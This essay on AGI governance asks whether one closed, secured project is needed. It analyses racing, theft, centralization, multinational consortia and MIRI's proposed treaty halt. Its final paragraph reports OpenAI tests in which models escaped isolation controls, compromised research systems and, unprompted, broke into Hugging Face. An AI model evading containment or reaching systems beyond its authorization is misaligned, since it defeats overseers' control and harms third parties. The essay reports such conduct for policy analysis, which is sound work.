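Yudkowsky derived his standards from a plan for a pivotal act, but people can want a closed, secured project with a long lead for other reasons. A hospital that bought a backup generator because it feared earthquakes should still keep it after learning that the area has no earthquakes, if storms also cut the power. Someone who refutes the case for a pivotal act has removed one reason for such a project and still has to examine the others.

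According to the dependence claim, no reason other than a pivotal act is enough to justify a single closed, secured AGI project. One counterexample would refute this, but it would have to support the whole demand that the project be single, closed and secured. A company's ordinary wish to protect its trade secrets justifies some security, but not defenses against foreign governments.

The most ambitious alternative is to argue that there should be only one AGI project. This goes further than Yudkowsky, who asks for one adequate project ahead of its rivals, but most of what he asks for follows if the argument works. A sole project has no rivals to stay ahead of, and to remain the only one, it must prevent its work from being published or stolen.

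*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, is the fullest analysis of the question. They define centralizing as merging the existing Western projects, which are mostly American, or shutting down all but the leading one. Only one project would then do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The paper covers racing, security and power.

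### Less racing between companies

Companies with competitors have a reason to hurry and may neglect safety to do so. A single project would remove most of that pressure, although teams inside it might still compete.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model of this effect. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. The reduction, measured in cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of danger added up), must be at least

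*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is what a company loses by waiting a month for its profits, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves its odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three companies, Gan uses 0.25% for *r*, 0.075 for *κ* and 0.5 for *π*, which gives a threshold of about 8.3%. Waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the prize.

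With one company, the formula gives 0.25%. A sole company would therefore choose the same pace as three companies bound by a common speed limit. The table gives Gan's results for the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
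| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common speed limit, adding at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common speed limit, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from three racing companies is only 25%, a common limit reduces it to about 4%. The best results also require a long near-pause. To get the risk down to 6%, companies would put just 0.06% of their computing power into capabilities research for almost six years.

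In Gan's model, having fewer companies lowers the risk, but a speed limit that binds all of them lowers it as much as a monopoly does. Voluntary restraint does much less. If only one of the three companies slows to the speed limit, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

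*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain number, all the firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Mergers can help in some versions of the model, but so can a cautious public project that works alongside private firms, which is a reason to add a project.

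Hadshar and Davidson object that competition can also improve safety. Companies may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers some support, since competition generally increases investment in safety in its model. But the competing firms in that model are customers who build products on one provider's AI, and the provider invests in safety because it can charge them more for a safer AI. This fits a single developer with many business customers at least as well as several rival developers. Customers also may not be able to recognize and reward a safer AI, because one with dangerous goals might behave perfectly well in everyday use.

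A merger of American companies wouldn't end the race with China, and Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify. They accept that pooling all the computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to defend a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under an American national project, the same rating it gives to lightly regulated private companies. These ratings are only judgments, but they suggest that centralizing would do little to reduce the risk Yudkowsky cares about most if the race simply moved from companies to countries.

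Secrecy could make such a race worse. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each choose at any moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. The firms may still race even if safety research advances at nearly the maximum speed of AI development. Gan notes that they also find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. If the same is true of countries, closed American and Chinese projects might race harder than projects open to each other's inspectors.

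### Fewer places to attack

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could put more money and government expertise into each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as the most secure, a project that the United States runs with its allies second, and corporate projects last. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that preventing capable states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

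Several readers of Forethought's analysis replied that with many projects, the weights are only as safe as the least secure project, because a thief needs only one copy. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. If a foreign government has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, and the same chance against each of three projects, it will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. Dividing its effort might reduce its chance against each project to 33%, but it would still succeed at least once 70% of the time. For three projects to be as safe overall as the single one, each would have to keep the chance of theft to about 21%.

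This assumes that every copy is equally dangerous and that each attempted theft succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a project that is a year behind has less worth stealing. The three companies might also use the same security software. A single flaw could then expose all three, but they would be less likely to have three separate flaws.

Hadshar and Davidson's main reply is that attackers would try harder. A single project would be a more valuable target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. They conclude that centralizing would probably help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal the weights.

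They also don't see why the American government couldn't provide strong security for several projects, or require it of them, though they say they aren't security experts. If the government could, the danger of theft would be a reason for high standards at every project, not for having only one. It would still be a reason for security that can withstand attacks by states, whatever a project plans to do with its AGI.

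### Fewer chances of a fatal system

The reader who put numbers on theft thought Forethought had missed a more important argument. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned AGIs. More projects mean more draws. If destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, one misaligned AGI does more harm than one aligned AGI can prevent, so people should make as few draws as possible.

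Small risks add up across projects. If each project has an independent 5% risk, the total risk is 5% with one project, 22.6% with five and 40.1% with ten.

Projects may not fail independently, though. If they all use the same training method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, ten projects are no more dangerous than one. The table also includes a case between these extremes, in which there is a 2.5% chance of a flaw that ruins every project, and each project has enough separate risk to bring its total to 5%.

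| Projects | Independent risks | Partly shared risks | Fully shared risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 24.8% | 5% |

AI companies do use similar methods, which weakens the urn argument. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that similarity can make racing worse. In their model, two firms decide when to release an AI that may be unsafe, and the firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Being first helps mainly if the rival's AI also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to take customers from. The more similar the two AIs are, the more likely they are to be both safe or both unsafe, so a firm that hopes its own AI is safe has more reason to hurry.

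Similarity also lets one firm learn from the other's release, which sometimes leads each to wait for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after the first release. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but not for an AI that has escaped or killed everyone.

The urn calculation also assumes that merging projects doesn't change the risk of each one. Two projects with independent 5% risks are slightly safer than a single project with a 10% risk, so a badly managed merger that doubled the remaining project's risk, perhaps because no competitor was left to point out mistakes, would do no good. But a merger that ended a race might make the remaining project much safer. In his main results, Gan isolates the effect of the race by giving each company a smaller share of the total hazard as companies join. When he keeps each company's share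 fixed instead, total risk still rises with every company he adds, up to five.

One of Forethought's authors replied that a good project might save everyone, just as a bad one might doom everyone. A single responsible laboratory could find an alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AIs seek power. If five projects each had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 1% chance that all five did. The 92% applies if one success protects the world, and the 1% applies if one failure can destroy it. The author expected good projects to matter more than bad ones now and for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AIs could design weapons able to end the world.

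The critic doubted that companies would share a solution, because doing so would give their competitors valuable secrets. Good evidence of danger might persuade the leading companies to stop, but open-source developers and others might catch up within one to three years.

The two moved closer together after AI companies released capable models that blatantly lied and people kept using them. The author became more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, going from six projects to two would cut the total risk from 26.5% to 9.8%. Going from two to one would cut it by less than five more percentage points, and would remove the only competitor.

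The urn argument is about how many risky systems get built more than how many organizations build them. If one project hurried through five generations of AGI, each with an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be 22.6%, the same as if five projects built one each. The critic wanted the single project to inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build another only when confident of the result. A regulator could impose the same process on several companies by requiring its approval for every large training run. The critic would call that centralization and Forethought wouldn't, but like the single project, it requires someone who can refuse permission.

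Governments can also add to the number of separate chances of losing control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and calls it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do so. If three governments each accepted a separate 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%, though none of them had agreed to more than 10%.

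### The price in concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson consider the question very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. It wouldn't have to sell its best AI to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have less access to that AI. It would also work more closely with the American government. A small group inside the project could more easily stage a coup, or build an AI secretly loyal to them, because few outsiders would have the expertise to expose it.

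Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Suppose centralizing would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover started at 8%, centralizing would reduce it by only 1.6 points, which is less than the four points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of takeover started at 90%, centralizing would reduce it by 18 points. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about misalignment could therefore agree with everything Forethought says about power and still want a single project.

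A single project might have fewer drawbacks if it were limited to pre-training and safety tests, and many companies could then adapt its models and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson like this idea, but they haven't seen a plan strong enough to stop a project from ignoring its limits once it has immense power. Competition might not prevent one project from gaining that much power either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

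### Keeping everyone else out

The benefits of a single project last only while no other project tries to build AGI. A new project can restart the race, give thieves another target and build a fatal AGI of its own. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of countries develop AGI together. It attributes most of the benefits to a monopoly on AGI development, whether legal or practical, combined with safeguards against dictatorship in the leading country. Its author has since become more hesitant about the project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

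The dependence claim is partly true. A single project always needs exclusion, meaning something that keeps others from building AGI, and a pivotal act is one way to get it. But a law, a treaty, a merger or a lasting lead could also keep others out. For instance, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the American government might be able to take control of so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a leading model, though the legal basis is disputed.

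A pivotal act would come too late to provide some of the benefits of a single project. A project can't use an aligned AGI to stop its rivals until it has one, and most of the racing and much of the danger from rivals that are nearly ready come before then. A pivotal act could prevent later projects from adding to the risk of catastrophe, but people who want a single project so that it can work slowly and carefully need to keep the others out from the beginning.

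Limiting the number of projects could reduce the risk even without keeping everyone out. If each project independently carried a 5% risk, going from ten projects to two would cut the total risk from 40.1% to 9.8%, even though the two would still be racing. Yudkowsky would see little benefit in this, because he puts the risk per project much higher.

The more slowly a single project works, the longer its rivals must be kept out. In Gan's model, going from the racing pace to the safest pace adds 51 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. An American monopoly relying on this lead alone would use it up long before the extra 51 months had passed. If no law, treaty or agreement with China could hold for the rest of that time, the project would have to hurry after all, or stop its rivals by force as soon as it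 could.

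## Keeping other projects out by law or treaty

Governments could use laws, inspections and control of the chip supply to keep rivals from building AGI, and they could start long before anyone has an AGI capable of stopping others by force. Some proposals would use these powers to protect a single project, while others would permit no project at all.

### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the case for one closed, secured project depends on a pivotal act. It proposes an institution, founded by treaty, that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A moratorium would bar everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations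 that go into training. Member governments would make cloud computing companies refuse larger jobs. They would also withhold advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

In Yudkowsky's plan, a project builds AGI and then uses it to stop the other projects. In this plan, a law or treaty stops them first, so the consortium can work slowly. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand and limit them. It would build something stronger only after proving the current models safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

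The project would still be extremely secretive. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison. People who left couldn't work on similar projects elsewhere, which addresses a gap a reader had noticed in Yudkowsky's standards. Even safety research would need vetting before publication because, for example, a method that got the same ability out of a smaller model might make the largest existing models much more powerful. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, adds security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities.

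The consortium needs this secrecy to stop anyone from stealing a model and running it where the treaty has no force, not to carry out a pivotal act. So there is a case for a single, closed, secured project that doesn't depend on one project overpowering the rest.

The consortium would also need to meet most of Yudkowsky's other standards. Safety research is its main purpose, so it needs the alignment mindset, and its members would share the benefits equally, which covers part of the common good standard. It would have no lawful competitors to stay ahead of, but any illegal project would have to be far behind. The proposal is vaguest about command, since member states would support the consortium collectively, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't settle who could order it to run or delete a model.

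They also leave aside whether governments would agree to this. A politically unrealistic counterexample can still show that the reasoning works, but it isn't much use as a plan. Yudkowsky warns that such an attempt would just add another dangerous competitor. That is less of a worry if the moratorium comes first, because the moratorium would still restrain everyone if the consortium failed.

Secrecy would be hard to keep in an institution with so many members. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb, and a similar leak from the consortium could be fatal. They propose that many countries join the moratorium but that only a few carefully chosen people do the most advanced research.

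*Taking control* also makes the consortium responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. If the consortium used its own AI to do this, the result would be close to a pivotal act, except that the member states would have authorized it beforehand.

### A project owned by a group of countries

William MacAskill's design for Forethought is more detailed about who would be in charge. He models it on Intelsat, the organization that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would hire one or more companies to build the AGI.

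The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Votes would be allocated by shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. But companies could buy shares without getting votes, so the real figure would be different.

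Other parts of the design make it harder for one country to take over the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part. MacAskill suggests a method like Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and so the secret, but one point reveals nothing because infinitely many lines pass through it. Requiring any six of nine members to cooperate works the same way, with a fifth-degree curve instead of a line.

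This protects weights in storage, but to run the model, the project normally has to put them back together, and a thief or a disloyal contractor could then copy them. Trustworthy command and opsec therefore have to extend to the company that does the work. MacAskill's draft treaty requires models that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, which is a stricter standard than Yudkowsky's "adequate".

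Members could train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, a thousand times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, they would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

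China could join, though not as a founder. If it refused and built its own AGI, losing trade would slow it down but might not stop it, since it could use chips it already had or made itself. The project would then need a lead over China. MacAskill would settle for a shorter lead than the year or two Yudkowsky wanted, because he thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

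Countries outside the project would also have reason to fear it. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought warns that countries that expect the first AGI project to rule the world might steal its model weights, skimp on safety to catch up, or attack it. Forethought therefore recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty later. Those assurances would be hard to make credible because outside countries, unlike the project's founders, couldn't shut down the data centers if the United States broke its word.

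MacAskill proposes that the founders renegotiate everything within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This avoids locking in a hasty arrangement, but it could leave the monopoly without agreed rules just when its AI is strongest.

### A national project

A single country can close or absorb rival projects at home by law, but it has no such power abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's technical governance team, describes an American national project in this position, mainly to warn against it. In its scenario, the government might take over the leading companies, or use the Defense Production Act to pressure them to join. The Act lets the government prioritize work it considers important for national defense. Export controls would hold back foreign projects for a while.

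In the long run, the project would try to get so far ahead that no other country could effectively resist it. It could then "quash any competing AI projects" and perhaps force other nations into an international system led by the United States. This would be a unilateral pivotal act against foreign rivals, carried out by a government rather than a laboratory. The national project therefore supports the claim that the case for a single closed project depends on a pivotal act more than it refutes it.

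It might end less violently. MIRI's team mentions promising to share the benefits, demonstrating what the AI can do, and convincing other countries that misaligned AI endangers them too. If any of these persuaded China to stop, the project wouldn't need a pivotal act.

An American national project would need to meet all six of Yudkowsky's standards, some in a stricter form. It would have to guard against sabotage as well as theft, and keep its lead over a country with enormous resources. MIRI's team refers readers to Yudkowsky's list for guidance on making sure that the project's leaders care about catastrophic risks and have good intentions. The team also suggests that the project might be safer if it aimed for one specific strategic ability instead of general superintelligence. This narrower goal is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a minimal AGI.

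The same work describes three alternatives. One is to leave AI companies mostly alone, which excludes nobody. Another is for countries to threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too far. This requires security that keeps out terrorists but is weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. MIRI's team prefers the third, in which countries first build the ability to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere and then use it to halt development.

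### How MIRI came to favor a halt

MIRI had once hoped that an adequate project would make such a halt unnecessary. In 2017 it began a new program of alignment research. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for better plans.

MIRI turned toward policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. It wanted governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Until recently, it had thought such an agreement so difficult to reach that it put more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI, which is the purpose of a pivotal act.

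MIRI's leaders said they changed their minds because they had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than they expected. At a US Senate forum, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

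These reasons have little to do with the objections Critch and Christiano raised. MIRI concluded that nobody was likely to have an AI they could trust with a pivotal act, not that such an act would be wrong or unnecessary. It still believed that something had to keep every project from building a dangerous AGI, and only its preferred method had changed.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities and wanted the institute to keep doing a substantial amount of research, especially work that would help regulators write safety standards. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at all with their present abilities, and should first make some people smarter, for example by uploading them. A halt that had to last until then might go on for decades.

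### What a halt has to guard

MIRI's team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

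Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft focuses on clusters of chips. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost two years.

Counting chips would stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP would do as much as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP did when the treaty began. Somebody could then train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned, with too little computation to need an inspector's approval. A single discovery can also speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer,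 the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. Member countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work on general AI methods, more efficient chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Its precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Closure would apply to every researcher in the field, most of whom never joined a secret project, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan it applies to a project's own staff, who agree to it.

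Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview these researchers and track where they work. This is feasible for a few thousand people, but much harder for the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences. And a small group with a new idea might need only ordinary computers.

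The table compares what Yudkowsky's standards demand of a project with what the corresponding safeguards would be under a halt.

| Standard | For an adequate project | Under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Leaders who understand the danger and can delete the AGI | Governments that don't abuse their power to inspect and use force |
| Closure | Staff keep discoveries secret | Nobody anywhere publishes or pursues restricted research |
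| Opsec | Thieves can't get the model weights | No hidden chip clusters, no smuggling, and inspectors who don't leak what they see |
| Common good commitment | Leaders restrain themselves after the pivotal act | Countries share the benefits of the AI they still permit |
| Alignment mindset | The people building the AGI expect it to be dangerous | The people deciding when to end the halt can tell whether alignment works |
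| Resources | A lead of a year or more | Enough warning to stop anyone who breaks the treaty |

A halt also requires openness that a closed project would find hard to accept. Developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take away storage devices or data, but they admit that inspections could still leak sensitive information.

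The United States couldn't achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next-closest country might catch up within a couple of years.

Other designs leave out some of these powers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI hardware would automatically report to the agency how much computation people were using. The agency would agree on computation limits with its member countries and could lower them as methods improved. This would be less intrusive than interviewing researchers, but if methods improved as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, the agency would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year just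 to keep it as effective.

Scher and colleagues thought their draft treaty would be enough if governments adopted it at once, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and worry less about how people used existing models. A year later, Anthropic's AI agents were doing alignment research. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what finished models work on, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to check.

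The halt might also end with an AGI project. Their possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what precautions an AGI project should take if countries allow one during a halt, and again refers readers to Yudkowsky's standards. MIRI's new plan may therefore only postpone the need for those standards.

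### Where governments stood in late 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of the United States Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none was law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. By then, the company would already have trained the model, and a thief could copy it. Hausenloy and colleagues objected to this kind of rule in 2023 because they feared that an AI could become dangerous during training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take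 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of these proposals would choose one project and shut down the others. A company that satisfied the regulator could keep competing, and a Chinese company could carry on as before. A limit on the growth of capabilities would come closest to what MIRI wants, but an American law could impose it only on developers under US jurisdiction.

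Britain was seeking an international agreement on AI. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker, Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

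Burnham has put an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

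That assessment would justify much stronger measures than the Compact. As announced, the Compact includes no limit on computation, no moratorium and no exclusive project, so countries could sign it and keep racing. It could still be a useful start. Scher and colleagues would introduce their own treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures, because they don't think there is enough political will for a full halt yet.

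### Whether a treaty is also coercion

A treaty strong enough to stop everyone would have to threaten people who never agreed to it. The draft by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's team lets any member country sabotage, seize or launch airstrikes on AI facilities as a last resort, even in countries outside the agreement. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky's question to Critch about violence therefore applies to this treaty too.

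These proposals for a ban on superintelligence include force because near-universal consent isn't enough. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world survived those four exceptions, but if MIRI is right, it wouldn't survive even one exception to a ban on superintelligence.

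Supporters of a treaty can reply that consent and shared enforcement change who has to be trusted. After a pivotal act, everyone depends on one project's leaders and on an AGI that those leaders may have misunderstood. Under a treaty, people have to trust governments instead of an AGI. Governments already have armies, and the two strongest would be watching each other. A country that used force would have to name its targets publicly and stop once the danger was over, and it couldn't annex territory or use the treaty as an excuse to change a government. Members could also relax the rules if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared.

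Scher and colleagues concede that people could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence would probably leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison will persuade only those who expect somebody to build superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone who doubts it would be accepting new surveillance to guard against a danger they consider remote.

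The reply about trust also works much better for the United States and China than for other countries. At first, those two would be the only members of the council that runs the coalition, and it could act only when both agreed. The council is supposed to review every use of force, but under the draft it apparently couldn't condemn an American strike unless the United States consented. Smaller countries would have to trust the two powers not to abuse the treaty, separately or together. The council could admit more members, but each would gain a veto over surprise inspections, including inspections of its own sites.

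## Which standards remain when many projects build AGI

By late 2026, no law, treaty or pivotal act had stopped anyone from trying to build AGI, and the leading developers were close together. In a scenario where this continues, several projects reach AGI within months of each other, none overpowers the rest, and governments shut none down. None can end the danger from the others, but any one of them could still destroy the world on its own, so most of Yudkowsky's list applies in some form.

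| Dimension | "Adequate" under the 2017 plan | With many projects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in command understands the danger, and technical leaders can delete the work | Someone who understands the danger can stop training, internal use or release | Kept |
| Closure | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it | Weights and capability methods stay private, but safety findings don't | Changed |
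| Opsec | Major governments can't steal the work silently without a nonroutine effort | Theft does less added harm, but the project must also keep its own AI from getting out | Weakened against thieves, extended to AI |
| Common good commitment | A commitment to humanity's considered wishes, with real moral humility | Honest dealing with the people a project puts at risk | Weakened |
| Alignment mindset | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it | The same, at every project | Kept |
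| Resources | A two-year lead over anyone else | Enough slack to delay a release or pause training | Long lead dropped |

### Security when theft isn't fatal

In the 2017 plan, theft could kill everyone, so every percentage point of theft risk is a percentage point of extinction risk. If several projects are close together, others will soon have a similar model anyway, because a rival will build one or somebody will release one. The added harm of a theft then comes from people having the model earlier.

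Theft adds a risk of roughly *q* × *h* × *a*, where *q* is the chance of theft, *h* is the yearly risk of catastrophe once anyone can use the model, and *a* is how many years sooner theft brings that access. Suppose a year of open access carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and theft brings access six months sooner. A theft then adds about one percentage point of risk. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, it lowers the overall risk by 0.2 points, compared with 20 points if theft made catastrophe certain.

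| Yearly risk under open access | Theft brings access forward by | Saved by cutting the chance of theft from 30% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | six months | about 0.2 points |
| 2% | two years | about 0.8 points |
| 20% | six months | about 2 points |
| Theft is fatal | (doesn't matter) | 20 points |

If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even 0.2 percentage points of risk would amount to 16 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of spending on guards and encryption. Under the 2017 plan, almost any sacrifice for security was worthwhile, but a project could now have too much security. If strict security slowed alignment work enough to add 0.3 points of risk, the project would be better off with less strict security.

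The formula leaves out some of the harm from theft. A government that steals a model and keeps it to itself doesn't give everyone access, but it may use the model for weapons or surveillance. It also catches up with the project it robbed, which then has less time to be careful. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could go from harmless to superintelligent very quickly, *h* could be close to 1, and theft would be nearly fatal again.

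The value of *a* depends on the thief. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind American developers, so a Chinese theft would give China access roughly that much sooner. A criminal gang or a terrorist group might never be able to train such a model, and without theft would have to wait until someone released one. If developers keep their weights private for years, stopping a theft by one of these groups could therefore prevent more harm than stopping a Chinese theft, and it is much easier.

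Yudkowsky's opsec standard is about people trying to get at the AI, but in 2026 developers also had trouble containing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of hacking ability in which OpenAI had reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, although nobody had told them to attack it.

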